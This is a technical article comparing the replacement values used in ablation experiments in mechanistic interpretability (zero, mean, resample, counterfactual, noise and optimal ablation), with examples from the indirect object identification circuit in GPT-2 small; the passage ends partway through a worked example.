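# Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation: what to put in place of a removed network component

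## Why does removing a component mean putting something in its place?

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, disables the part, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms that people can understand. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of language models, loosely compares ablation to a knockout experiment in biology, which removes a gene to learn what the gene does.

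Unlike an organism, which can lack a gene, a network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and every operation that uses the disabled part's output still needs a number as input. Disabling a part therefore means choosing a value to insert in place of its output. Researchers have inserted zeros, averages, the part's outputs on other inputs, and constants trained for the purpose. The same part can look important under one of these choices and unimportant under another.

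### How a transformer adds up its parts

Most of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between the tokens and the logits, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and two kinds of component add to it in each layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks with one hidden layer of neurons) transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that appears in most of the studies below, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads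 and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each MLP block has 3,072 neurons, according to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

The word "add" is literal. The usual description of an attention layer stacks the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result is a plain sum of independent terms. At any point in the network, then:

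residual stream = starting vector + outputs of all heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far

A component in a later layer receives this total, not the separate terms, and nothing in the total marks a term as missing.

Deleting an attention head is the same as setting its output to zero, because that output is one term in a sum, the residual stream. Deletion is therefore already a choice of value, and nothing in ordinary training makes zero the right one. If the head's output on normal text always lies near some vector far from zero, the later weights have adapted to that vector. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) suggested that later parts of the model might rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias term, a fixed offset in the sum, and that this might be why zeros gave noisy results. Removing a large term also changes the scale of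 everything that remains, because LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it.

An extreme case would be a head that adds the same vector whatever the input. Bhargav and Gu (2024) argue in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* that replacing such a head's output with zeros could badly damage the model's predictions, even though the head carries no information about the input. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of vectors, and the heads in its middle layer seem to come close to this case. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages over 1,000 samples doubled the mean squared error, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They did not measure how much harm zeros would have done.

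Oskin (2026) writes in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has "no null value" for a component's output. Even *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zeros for its main experiments, calls zero an arbitrary value.

A network could in principle be trained to treat a particular value as null. Dropout, for example, sets random activations to zero during training, so that the final network can work without some of them. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) accept that zeros would then be a fair stand-in for "no information", but they point out two problems. Retraining changes the model under study, and a network trained with dropout tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the job of any one of them harder to locate.

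### Measuring the damage

The notation below comes from Li and Janson. M(x) is the model's output on input x. A(x) is the activation of component A, the number or vector that A produces on x. A head or MLP block produces one vector at every token position, and an experimenter may replace all of them or only some.

M(x, a) is the model's output on x when the researcher holds the component at the value a. The model runs normally up to the component, a replaces A(x), and the model then computes every later component from the altered total. The change can spread, since a later head may attend to a different word and so produce a different output. Holding the component at its own activation changes nothing, so M(x, A(x)) = M(x). An ablation is a replacement that discards the component's information about x, and the replacement value a is called the baseline.

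The *ablation loss gap* is how much worse the model does, on average over a task, when a researcher ablates a component. Write X for a prompt drawn at random from the task, and L for a measure of the mismatch between two outputs:

ablation loss gap = average over X of L( M(X, a), M(X) )

The full definition also subtracts the intact model's mismatch with itself, which is zero here. When the baseline is random, the average also covers its possible values.

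For language models, L is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the ablated model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the intact model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two words and the ablated model splits it 50 to 50, the divergence is about 0.37.

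Li and Janson give a reason to compare the ablated model with the original model's predictions rather than with the correct answers. A component may reduce accuracy on the task being studied while improving it elsewhere, so the ablated model can beat the original on that task. Removing the component would then improve a score based on correct answers, and the resulting explanation would omit a mechanism that the model uses. No ablated version can do better than the original when the score is based on the original's own predictions. This comparison also needs fewer samples, because a probability distribution holds far more information than one correct word.

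Many studies use a narrower measure, the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 2.7. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, favors this measure when several disagree. But it covers only two tokens, so if an ablation makes both answers less likely by the same factor, the logit difference doesn't change while the KL divergence grows. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that removing components can raise or lower the logit difference, whereas the KL divergence is never negative.

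### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues devised the task used in most of the later experiments, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right next word is "John", the indirect object of the sentence. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

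Researchers still use the IOI task. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), it is convenient because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with earlier work. But the task is artificial and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so a result on IOI is evidence about one narrow behaviour in one old model.

Each IOI prompt has an ABC version that uses the same template with three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave the apple to". The sentence is still grammatical and a name is still a natural next word, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't determine which name should follow. Researchers run the model on the ABC prompts, collect the activations, and insert them as replacements in runs on the IOI prompts.

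### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers also use ablation to test whether a small subset of the network, called a circuit, carries out a task. To specify a circuit, they represent the network as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges run from each component to the later components that use its output.

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split a head's input into one term per earlier component and replace a single term for that head alone. This is called edge ablation. Node ablation replaces a component's output for all later components at once. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this disturbs many paths through the network, with possible side effects. Edges far outnumber nodes. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, partly because they count each head's three uses of the residual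 stream separately (two to work out where to attend, one for what to copy).

Wang and colleagues found a circuit for IOI that contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. They interpret it as a simple procedure that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate token heads mark the second occurrence of a name. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", the repeated name) pass this mark along, and their output makes the name mover heads attend less to the repeated name. The name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

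A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour while the rest of the model is ablated. Let F(x) be the output of the model in that state. A common score is the percentage of logit difference recovered, which Miller and colleagues write as:

100 × [ F(x)<sub>correct</sub> − F(x)<sub>incorrect</sub> ] / [ M(x)<sub>correct</sub> − M(x)<sub>incorrect</sub> ]

The subscripts mark the logits of the right and wrong names. A score of 100 percent means the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the full model does. A higher score means it separates them more strongly, and a negative score means it gives the wrong name the higher logit.

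The IOI circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues got this figure by replacing the heads outside the circuit with averages over ABC prompts and leaving the MLP blocks intact. A different baseline could have given a different figure for the same 26 heads, because the score depends on what fills the rest of the network. Oskin's results suggest how large the effect could be. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, Oskin kept only the components identified as responsible for each prediction and replaced everything else. 33 percent of the predictions survived when the replacements were zeros, but only 3 percent survived when they were activations from other inputs.

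### One head under two baselines

The difficulty arises even with a single head. A head might do nothing but signal that some name has occurred twice. A name always occurs twice in IOI prompts, so the head's output is nearly the same vector every time, and its average over those prompts is close to that vector. Replacing the output with this average barely changes what later heads receive, so the ablation loss gap is close to zero and the head appears to do nothing.

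No name repeats in ABC prompts, so the head's average output over them lacks the signal that identifies the repeated name. If we replace the head's output with this average on the same IOI prompts as before, the S-inhibition heads no longer receive that signal, the logit difference falls, and the head appears vital.

Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts because, they argued, averages over IOI prompts would have left too much useful information in place. They based this argument on the design of the task and did not measure the effect head by head. The real duplicate token heads are also less clear-cut than the imaginary one. Wang and colleagues report that these heads also write the position of the name's first occurrence. That position varies between prompts, so an average over IOI prompts would blur it and probably do some damage.

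## What do zero, mean and resample ablation each insert?

Both averages in that example count as mean ablation, yet they give opposite verdicts on the same head. Splitting an activation into two parts shows why:

A(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the component's average activation over a *reference distribution*, the set of inputs from which researchers take averages or draw replacements. The deviation d(x) is the component's activation on input x minus μ. Since μ is the same for every input, only d(x) can carry information about x. Ablation is meant to destroy d(x). The baselines differ in what they do to μ and what they put in place of d(x).

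### Zero ablation

Zero ablation computes M(x, 0), where 0 is a vector of zeros, so μ and d(x) both disappear. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's term in the attention sum by a mask variable and set that variable to 0 to remove the head. They removed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence. Only eight removals changed the translation score significantly, and half of those improved it.

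Michel and colleagues also wanted to make models smaller and faster. Zero is the right value for that purpose, because a model with a head's output set to zero computes the same thing as a smaller model without that head.

Interpretability researchers use the same operation to learn what a head does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses two versions of it. A full ablation replaces the head's output with zeros and lets the model recompute everything that follows. A pattern-preserving ablation first runs the intact model and records where every head attends. It then runs the model again with one head zeroed and the later heads forced to attend to the same places, so only the content they copy can change. The paper's main results use the second version, which would miss much of the effect of some heads. For example, an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit acts mainly by changing where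 the name mover heads attend, so zeroing it with their attention frozen would seem to do little harm.

The same researchers warned that removing a head might shift the input to an MLP block and "break" its neurons by changing their effective bias, even if the head had no meaningful role. In terms of the split, this damage comes from losing μ, not from losing information about the input.

Zero ablation is still used. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroed the most induction-like 2 percent of heads in each layer and compared the damage with that from zeroing equally many random heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The random heads lose their average outputs too, so the comparison partly controls for that loss. It controls for it fully only if both groups' averages matter equally to the rest of the network.

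Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed small groups of heads in two reasoning models. When they zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the smaller model's scores on all four benchmarks fell to zero, including one that had been 66.2. The same kind of ablation raised the larger model's score on a mathematics contest from 40.0 to 50.0. The smaller model's scores may have collapsed because the heads carried information every task needs, or because later layers depended on a constant part of the heads' output that zeroing removed. Zero ablation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

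### Mean ablation

Mean ablation leaves the constant in place. Write X′ for an input drawn at random from the reference distribution, and E for the average over such draws. The ablated model is then:

M(x, E[A(X′)]) = M(x, μ)

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, so it removes only the deviation from that average. Li and Janson list a 2020 paper by Ghorbani and Zou as an earlier use, with averages taken over the training distribution. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to define what the IOI circuit computes, and likened it to a bias correction in earlier work by Nanda and Lieberum. They say it removes information that varies across the reference distribution, such as which name a head is outputting, and preserves information that is constant, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name.

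Whether a piece of information is "constant" depends on the prompts. A component has no single μ, only a μ for each reference distribution.

### Resample ablation

Resample ablation inserts the component's activation on another input, drawn independently of the present one:

M(x, A(X′)) = M(x, μ + d(X′))

Resample ablation keeps a component's average activation and replaces the original input's deviation from that average with another input's. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* made this the basis of a general method for testing hypotheses about how a network works. The argument is that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a behaviour, they mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, although the network may still rely on their usual distribution. If they meant that the network never uses the activations at all, they could test the claim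 by inserting enormous numbers, which would break any real model.

Resampling tests this weaker claim directly. Over many draws, the inserted activations have the same distribution as the real ones but no longer depend on the current input. According to Redwood Research, zero and mean ablation evaluate a slightly different model, one that lacks the component's normal variation. If a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, mean ablation inserts 0, a value the component never produces.

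But d(X′) carries specific information about an input that the model isn't processing, and the rest of the network may use that information. The measured damage therefore includes the effect of inserting misleading information as well as the effect of losing information.

### Counterfactual ablation

A researcher can limit the misinformation by choosing the other input with care. Counterfactual ablation uses a matched prompt, written π(x), that keeps most of x and changes only the words relevant to the task:

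M(x, A(π(x)))

For IOI, π(x) can be the ABC version of the same sentence. If x is about a store and an apple, so is π(x), and what the component encodes about stores, apples or grammar stays roughly the same. Counterfactual mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, inserts the average activation over such prompts, E[A(π(X′))]. Names vary between papers. Miller and colleagues, for instance, use "resample ablation" for inserting any activation taken from a corrupted prompt, matched to x or not.

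Activations from two matched prompts for the same sentence can carry quite different information. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swap the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On IOI they replace the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" becomes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", and the right answer changes from "John" to "Mary". An ABC prompt has no right answer between the original two names, so its activations carry no information about which one is right, whereas activations from the flipped prompt favor the wrong one.

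Zhang and Nanda ran the model on the corrupted prompt and restored one component's activation from the clean prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls this denoising, and uses noising for the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. Only noising is ablation in the sense used here. Denoising finds activations that are sufficient to bring a behaviour back, and noising finds activations that are necessary to keep it. The results can differ a great deal. If either of two heads can supply the information a behaviour needs, removing one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back.

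### Gaussian noise

Another approach adds random noise to the original value instead of replacing it:

M(x, A(x) + ε)

where each number in ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. The best-known version, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), applies the noise at the input to the network. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts about 1,000 facts that it knew. They added noise to the embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens) of the words naming the subject, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. They repeated each run with ten samples of noise. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0 to 8.47 percent. They then restored clean activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back.

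*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses this method with the same setting, applying noise of three standard deviations to models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right.

Redwood Research objected that noise of a fixed size might have no effect on an activation of much larger scale, and that it takes the model off its usual distribution. A noised prompt also has no alternative answer, unlike a prompt about the Colosseum, so Zhang and Nanda had to take the wrong answer from their word-swapped prompts to compute a logit difference for the noised ones. They recommend swapping words instead, partly because the result is still an ordinary prompt.

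### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the inserted value is statistically independent of the current input x, and *partial* if it can depend on x. Adding Gaussian noise is partial because the result still includes A(x). Counterfactual ablation is partial because π(x) is built from x, and Li and Janson point out that the inserted activation may contain information that helps with the task.

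| Baseline | Value inserted | What happens to the average μ | What replaces the deviation d(x) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Nothing | Total |
| Mean | μ | Kept | Nothing | Total |
| Resample | A(X′) | Kept | Deviation of an unrelated input | Total |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Kept where the matched prompts share it | Deviation of the matched prompt | Partial |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))] | Kept where the matched prompts share it | Nothing | Total |
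| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε | Kept | The original deviation plus noise | Partial |

Optimal ablation is also total, because it inserts a constant, trained to do the least damage. The entry for counterfactual mean ablation assumes one average for the whole task. Wang and colleagues instead computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the sentence's grammar intact. Their baseline therefore depends on the template of x and is, strictly, partial.

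### One head, six replacements

The name mover heads of the IOI circuit show how these ablations differ in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads are active at the last token, where they put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. In a copying test, the input name was among the five tokens a name mover head promoted most strongly over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

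Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a head adds 1 to the logit of every first name, which amounts to the information that a name comes next. It adds a further 2 to the logit of the name it copies. The prompts draw evenly on 100 names, and the correct answer to the present one is "John". In general text, suppose that the head does this at one position in 50 and is silent elsewhere. The head's direct contributions to the logits are then:

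| Activation inserted | John | Mary | Tom | John minus Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head's own | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over IOI or ABC prompts | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Mean over general text | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| From another IOI prompt, with answer "Tom" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| From the flipped prompt, with answer "Mary" | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Zeros, both kinds of mean and the random prompt all reduce the head's contribution to the logit difference from 2 to 0. A study that reported only this direct effect would find no difference between them. The KL divergence would differ, because zeros and the general-text mean make all names less likely compared with other words, while the activation from the random prompt promotes "Tom", a name that isn't in the sentence. The flipped prompt changes the logit difference by 4, twice as much as removing the head's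 information does, because it also supplies the opposite information.

### The choice of prompts

For this imaginary name mover head, the averages over IOI prompts and over ABC prompts are the same, because averaging removes any particular name. Both averages keep the information that a name comes next, but only the IOI average keeps the signal of the repetition head described earlier. An average over general text loses nearly all of the next-name information and the repetition signal, because most positions in ordinary text neither precede a name nor repeat one.

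With a wider reference distribution, the inserted value thus carries less information about the task, and the intact components must do more of it. If a circuit has to work while general-text averages fill the rest of the model, it must include whatever determines that the next word is a name. ABC averages already supply that information.

The purpose of a study can determine which data to average over. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, wanted to stop GPT-2 small from producing toxic text without harming its other abilities. In their version of mean ablation, they averaged over the training set, which they approximated with 10,000 samples of web text. An average over prompts for one narrow task would have made little sense because the edited model had to work on all kinds of text.

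The reference distribution determines which false information resample ablation inserts. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on other IOI sentences. When the other sentence had different names but the repeated name first occurred at the same position, the logit difference fell by less than 8 percent of the drop caused by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When the position differed, it fell by at least 88 percent of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads mainly encode this position, which has only two possible values in IOI prompts because the repeated name comes either first or second in the opening clause.

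If both orders are equally common, a random IOI prompt will supply the correct position half the time and the wrong one the other half. The average damage then combines runs where the ablation changed almost nothing with runs where it directed the model to the wrong name. Mean ablation over the same prompts would insert a blend of the two positions every time.

### Settings behind the name

The terms "mean ablation" and "resample ablation" only partly describe an experiment. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known circuit studies on six choices, including the kind of component, the value inserted and the token positions affected. No two studies made the same six choices. Several smaller settings also determine what goes into the network.

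For mean ablation, a researcher can average a component's activations separately at each token position or pool all positions. The example prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, and a name mover head acts at the last one. If the head is inactive elsewhere, a pooled average contains only a fourteenth of its usual signal that a name comes next, so pooled mean ablation is closer to zero ablation at the last token. Averaging by position can mix tokens with different roles, since the seventh token may be a noun in one template and a preposition in another. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template for this reason.

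In models such as GPT-2, a head can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. When all prompts in a template start with the same word, they all have the same activation there. Position-by-position mean or resample ablation then leaves that activation unchanged, while zeros and pooled averages change it. Changing it could affect many heads at once, because heads often attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact earlier matches. The rule recovered about 65 percent of the loss difference that ablating the head had caused. Readers therefore need to know whether an experiment exempted the first position from ablation.

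**Prompts of unequal length.** Inserting an activation from another prompt at the same position requires the two prompts to line up token by token. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, and Zhang and Nanda replaced words only with others that had the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models handle damaged input, could not use position-by-position patching where words had been dropped or distracting text added. It limited the method to replaced and misspelled words, and excluded pairs whose two versions still differed in length. Such experiments therefore support conclusions only about prompts that line up.

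**The number of samples.** An average over n randomly drawn prompts is not exactly μ. It equals

μ + [ d(x₁) + … + d(xₙ) ] / n

Averaging activations over n sampled prompts is resample ablation when n = 1 and approaches mean ablation as n grows. If the draws are independent, the variance of the average is 1/n that of a single draw. Miller and colleagues report that the IOI averages used about seven ABC prompts per template, so about a seventh of the variance remained, and they found that the circuit's score depended on the number of prompts. Resample ablation needs many draws for a different reason: the result of each draw depends on which prompt was sampled.

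When researchers resample many components at once, they can take all the activations from one other prompt or use a new prompt for each component. Using a single prompt keeps the inserted activations consistent with one another. If the prompts differ, one head's output may indicate that the answer is "Tom" while another's indicates "Anna". Redwood Research's algorithm uses the same random prompt for all the supposedly unimportant inputs to a given component, but can use different prompts for different components.

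### Where the code intervenes

All of this assumes that the code changes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a mistake that is easy to make with attention heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the layer's output matrix to get the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

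To ablate the first head, the code must zero the first 64 numbers before the multiplication. The matrix then mixes the heads, so each of the 768 numbers in the layer's final output can contain a contribution from all 12. Zeroing the first 64 numbers of that output instead removes a little of every head and leaves most of the first head in place. The mistake is easy to make because standard software gives ready access to the final output. Huang found it while auditing existing code.

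Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each of the 200 prompts Huang generated had four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should then produce the fourth. Huang measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, using half of the prompts to rank the heads and the other half to check the result.

The heads' effects in the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five out of 144 would also have no overlap about 84 percent of the time, so the faulty ranking was no better than chance at finding the right heads. The same comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

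The correct version ranked the heads in nearly the same order on both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the prompts held back for checking, zeroing one of its top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.029, and none of 1,000 random sets of five matched the top five.

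Huang tested only zero ablation, on one artificial task and two closely related models, and did not measure how many published studies contain the error. But the algebra applies to any baseline. Inserting averages or another prompt's values into 64 of the mixed numbers would also alter every head a little. A correct replacement can change either a head's 64 numbers before the multiplication or that head's own 768-number term in the sum afterwards. These are equivalent because multiplying by a fixed matrix turns zeros into zeros and averages into averages. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* gives a formula that places the zeros before the output matrix, so readers can check this point.

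## How far does each baseline push the model from its normal activations?

Even when the code changes the right component, the inserted value can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Training used only real inputs, so it gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour in such a state. If the output gets worse, that may reflect how the network fails in unusual states rather than what the component does.

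Researchers call these states off-distribution, a term that covers three situations. The inserted value may be one that the component never produces. It may be one that the component normally produces, but never alongside the activations that the researcher left in place. Or later components, which compute from the altered total, may produce activations that never occur on real inputs.

Suppose a head outputs a "John" vector on some prompts and a "Mary" vector on others. Zero would be an unusual output for this head. The "Mary" vector would be a normal output, but inserting it while every other head signals "John" would create an unusual combination. If a later neuron activates only when heads signal different names, which never happens on real text, the insertion would activate that neuron too.

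An unusual replacement value does no harm if later layers don't use the unusual part, but a normal value can still cause unusual computations in those layers.

### The average displacement of each baseline

The split A(x) = μ + d(x) gives the distance between the inserted value and the one it replaces. Subtracting A(x) from each baseline leaves:

- zero: 0 − A(x) = −μ − d(x)
- mean: μ − A(x) = −d(x)
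- resample: A(X′) − A(x) = d(X′) − d(x)

The next step is to square the length of each difference and average over inputs. Write V for the average of ‖d(X)‖², which is the component's variance summed over all the numbers in its activation. Deviations average to zero, so the cross term between μ and d(x) vanishes. The cross term between d(X′) and d(x) vanishes as well, because the two inputs are independent. The average squared displacements are then:

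- zero: V + ‖μ‖²
- mean: V
- resample: 2V

Suppose a component outputs a single number, either 4 or 6, equally often, so its mean is 5 and its variance is 1. Zero ablation moves the output by 4 or 6, for an average squared displacement of (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation always moves it by 1, for an average squared displacement of 1. Resample ablation leaves it unchanged half the time and moves it by 2 the other half, for an average squared displacement of (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

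Zero ablation does badly here because the component's mean is large compared with its variation. If ‖μ‖² is smaller than V, zero ablation moves the activation less than resample ablation does. For a component whose outputs average to nearly zero, zero and mean ablation are almost the same operation.

Replacing an activation with a constant c moves it by an average squared distance of V + ‖c − μ‖², where μ is the mean activation and V is the total variance around it. The mean therefore gives the smallest average squared displacement of any constant, and the constant used in optimal ablation moves the activation at least as far. An average over n random prompts gives an expected V(1 + 1/n), which is about 1.14V for the roughly seven prompts per template used to compute the IOI averages.

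These formulas assume that the reference and task distributions are the same. If they differ, each of the last two results increases by the squared distance between their average activations. An average over general text can therefore be further from a component's activations on IOI prompts than a resampled IOI activation is.

For counterfactual ablation, the displacement depends on how closely the matched activation follows the original. If both have the same mean and variance V, and their correlation is ρ, the average squared displacement is 2V(1 − ρ). A matched prompt that preserves most of what the component encodes moves the activation very little. But if the matched prompt always turns a 4 into a 6 and a 6 into a 4, then ρ is −1 and the average squared displacement is 4, twice that for a random prompt.

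### A close value may never occur

Resample ablation moves the value further than mean ablation does, but it always inserts a value that the component produces. Mean ablation inserts the mean, 5, which the component never outputs.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes mean ablation as reducing the risk of unusual activations that never occur in normal operation. This is often true compared with zero ablation, but mean ablation can carry a higher risk than resampling.

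Suppose the next step in the network computes (a − 5)², where a is the component's output. Both 4 and 6 give 1, so this step produces the same result on every real input and the model makes no use of the component's variation. The baselines give:

| Baseline | Value inserted | Average squared displacement | Produced on real inputs? | Result of (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
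| Zero | 0 | 26 | No | 25 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Optimal | 4 (or 6) | 2 | Yes | 1 |

Mean ablation changes the result from 1 to 0, which this step never produces on real inputs. If later layers depend on the 1, the experiment shows damage, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the information in the component's variation. Resample ablation correctly shows no damage.

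Mean ablation can push the model away from its normal activations when a component's activations form separate clusters, because the average of two clusters can fall in the empty space between them. This is a problem when later computation isn't linear. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mean-ablated with an average of activations from trials in which a model reported high confidence and trials in which it reported low confidence. They caution that this average does not encode medium confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give the vector for "mediocre".

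The mean is also shorter than a typical activation. Its squared length is ‖μ‖², while the average squared length of real activations is ‖μ‖² + V. If a component's activations point in many directions and roughly cancel, the mean is near zero even if every activation is long.

A trained constant avoids the problem in this example, because 4 and 6 both give the lowest possible loss. But optimal ablation doesn't require the constant to be near real values, since it is trained only to minimize loss on the task. If the next step only checked whether the number was above 3, then 5, 50 and 5,000 would all work equally well.

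### Real values in combinations that never occur

Resample ablation always gives the component a value that is normal on its own, but that value can be abnormal in combination with the model's other activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this for a two-dimensional activation in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Suppose the real activations fill a circle of radius r, with coordinates measured from its centre. Patching takes the first coordinate from one real activation and the second from another. If those activations are the rightmost point, (r, 0), and the topmost point, (0, r), the patched activation is (r, r). It is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the circle even though each of its coordinates occurs on real inputs.

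Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of dimensions. Patched points are certain to stay inside a region only if the region contains every combination of its coordinate values. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify. For any other convex region, some patches land outside, but the proof doesn't show how many or how far. In the circular case, patched points drawn at random are no further from the centre, on average, than real ones.

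The same reasoning applies when the patch replaces a component's whole activation. Resample ablation is guaranteed to produce a normal combination of activations only if every activation of that component can occur with every state of the rest of the network.

Another of their examples shows what can go wrong. A layer receives four numbers and computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the sign of y determines the model's decision. On real inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. One input produces (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1. Another produces (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. If a researcher replaces h₂ in the first input with its value from the second, the layer receives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1.

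The patch switched the decision to that of the second input only by breaking the cancellation, so it would be wrong to conclude that h₂ carries the information behind the decision. Other baselines break the cancellation too. If these are the only two inputs, the mean of h₂ is 2, and inserting it gives y = 0 for both. Inserting zero gives y = 2 for both. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but the example shows that an experiment can be unrealistic even when it uses real values.

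### Is any internal ablation on-distribution?

Li and Janson point out that the values of internal components are often deterministically related. The objection that a baseline is off-distribution therefore applies to nearly all baselines, which makes it a weaker argument against any particular one.

A head's output is a fixed function of the residual stream it receives, so once the earlier activations are set, the head can produce only one output, A(x). Replacing A(x) with any other value, whether zero, a mean, a trained constant or an activation from another prompt, creates a combination of activations that the intact model could not have produced. By this strict standard, an ablation is on-distribution only if the replacement equals A(x).

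The strict standard is too demanding to be very useful, because later components receive only the total in the residual stream. A combination of terms that no real input produces can still add up to nearly the same total as a real input. A more practical test is how unusual the total is and whether later components respond to what is unusual about it.

Baselines can differ a great deal in how far they push the model from its normal activations. Counterfactual ablation uses matched prompts, so it is more likely to insert an activation that is consistent with the rest of the network. Li and Janson regard this as the main reason researchers use it so widely. They count the damage from conflicting information as a form of spoofing, separate from the loss of the component's own information.

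### What later layers do with an unusual activation

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an unusual activation can change the output through a route that the model never normally uses. The network passes four input numbers to three hidden units and adds up the units' outputs. It assigns the input to class A if the sum is positive. The units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

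The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The four real activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit outputs zero on all of them.

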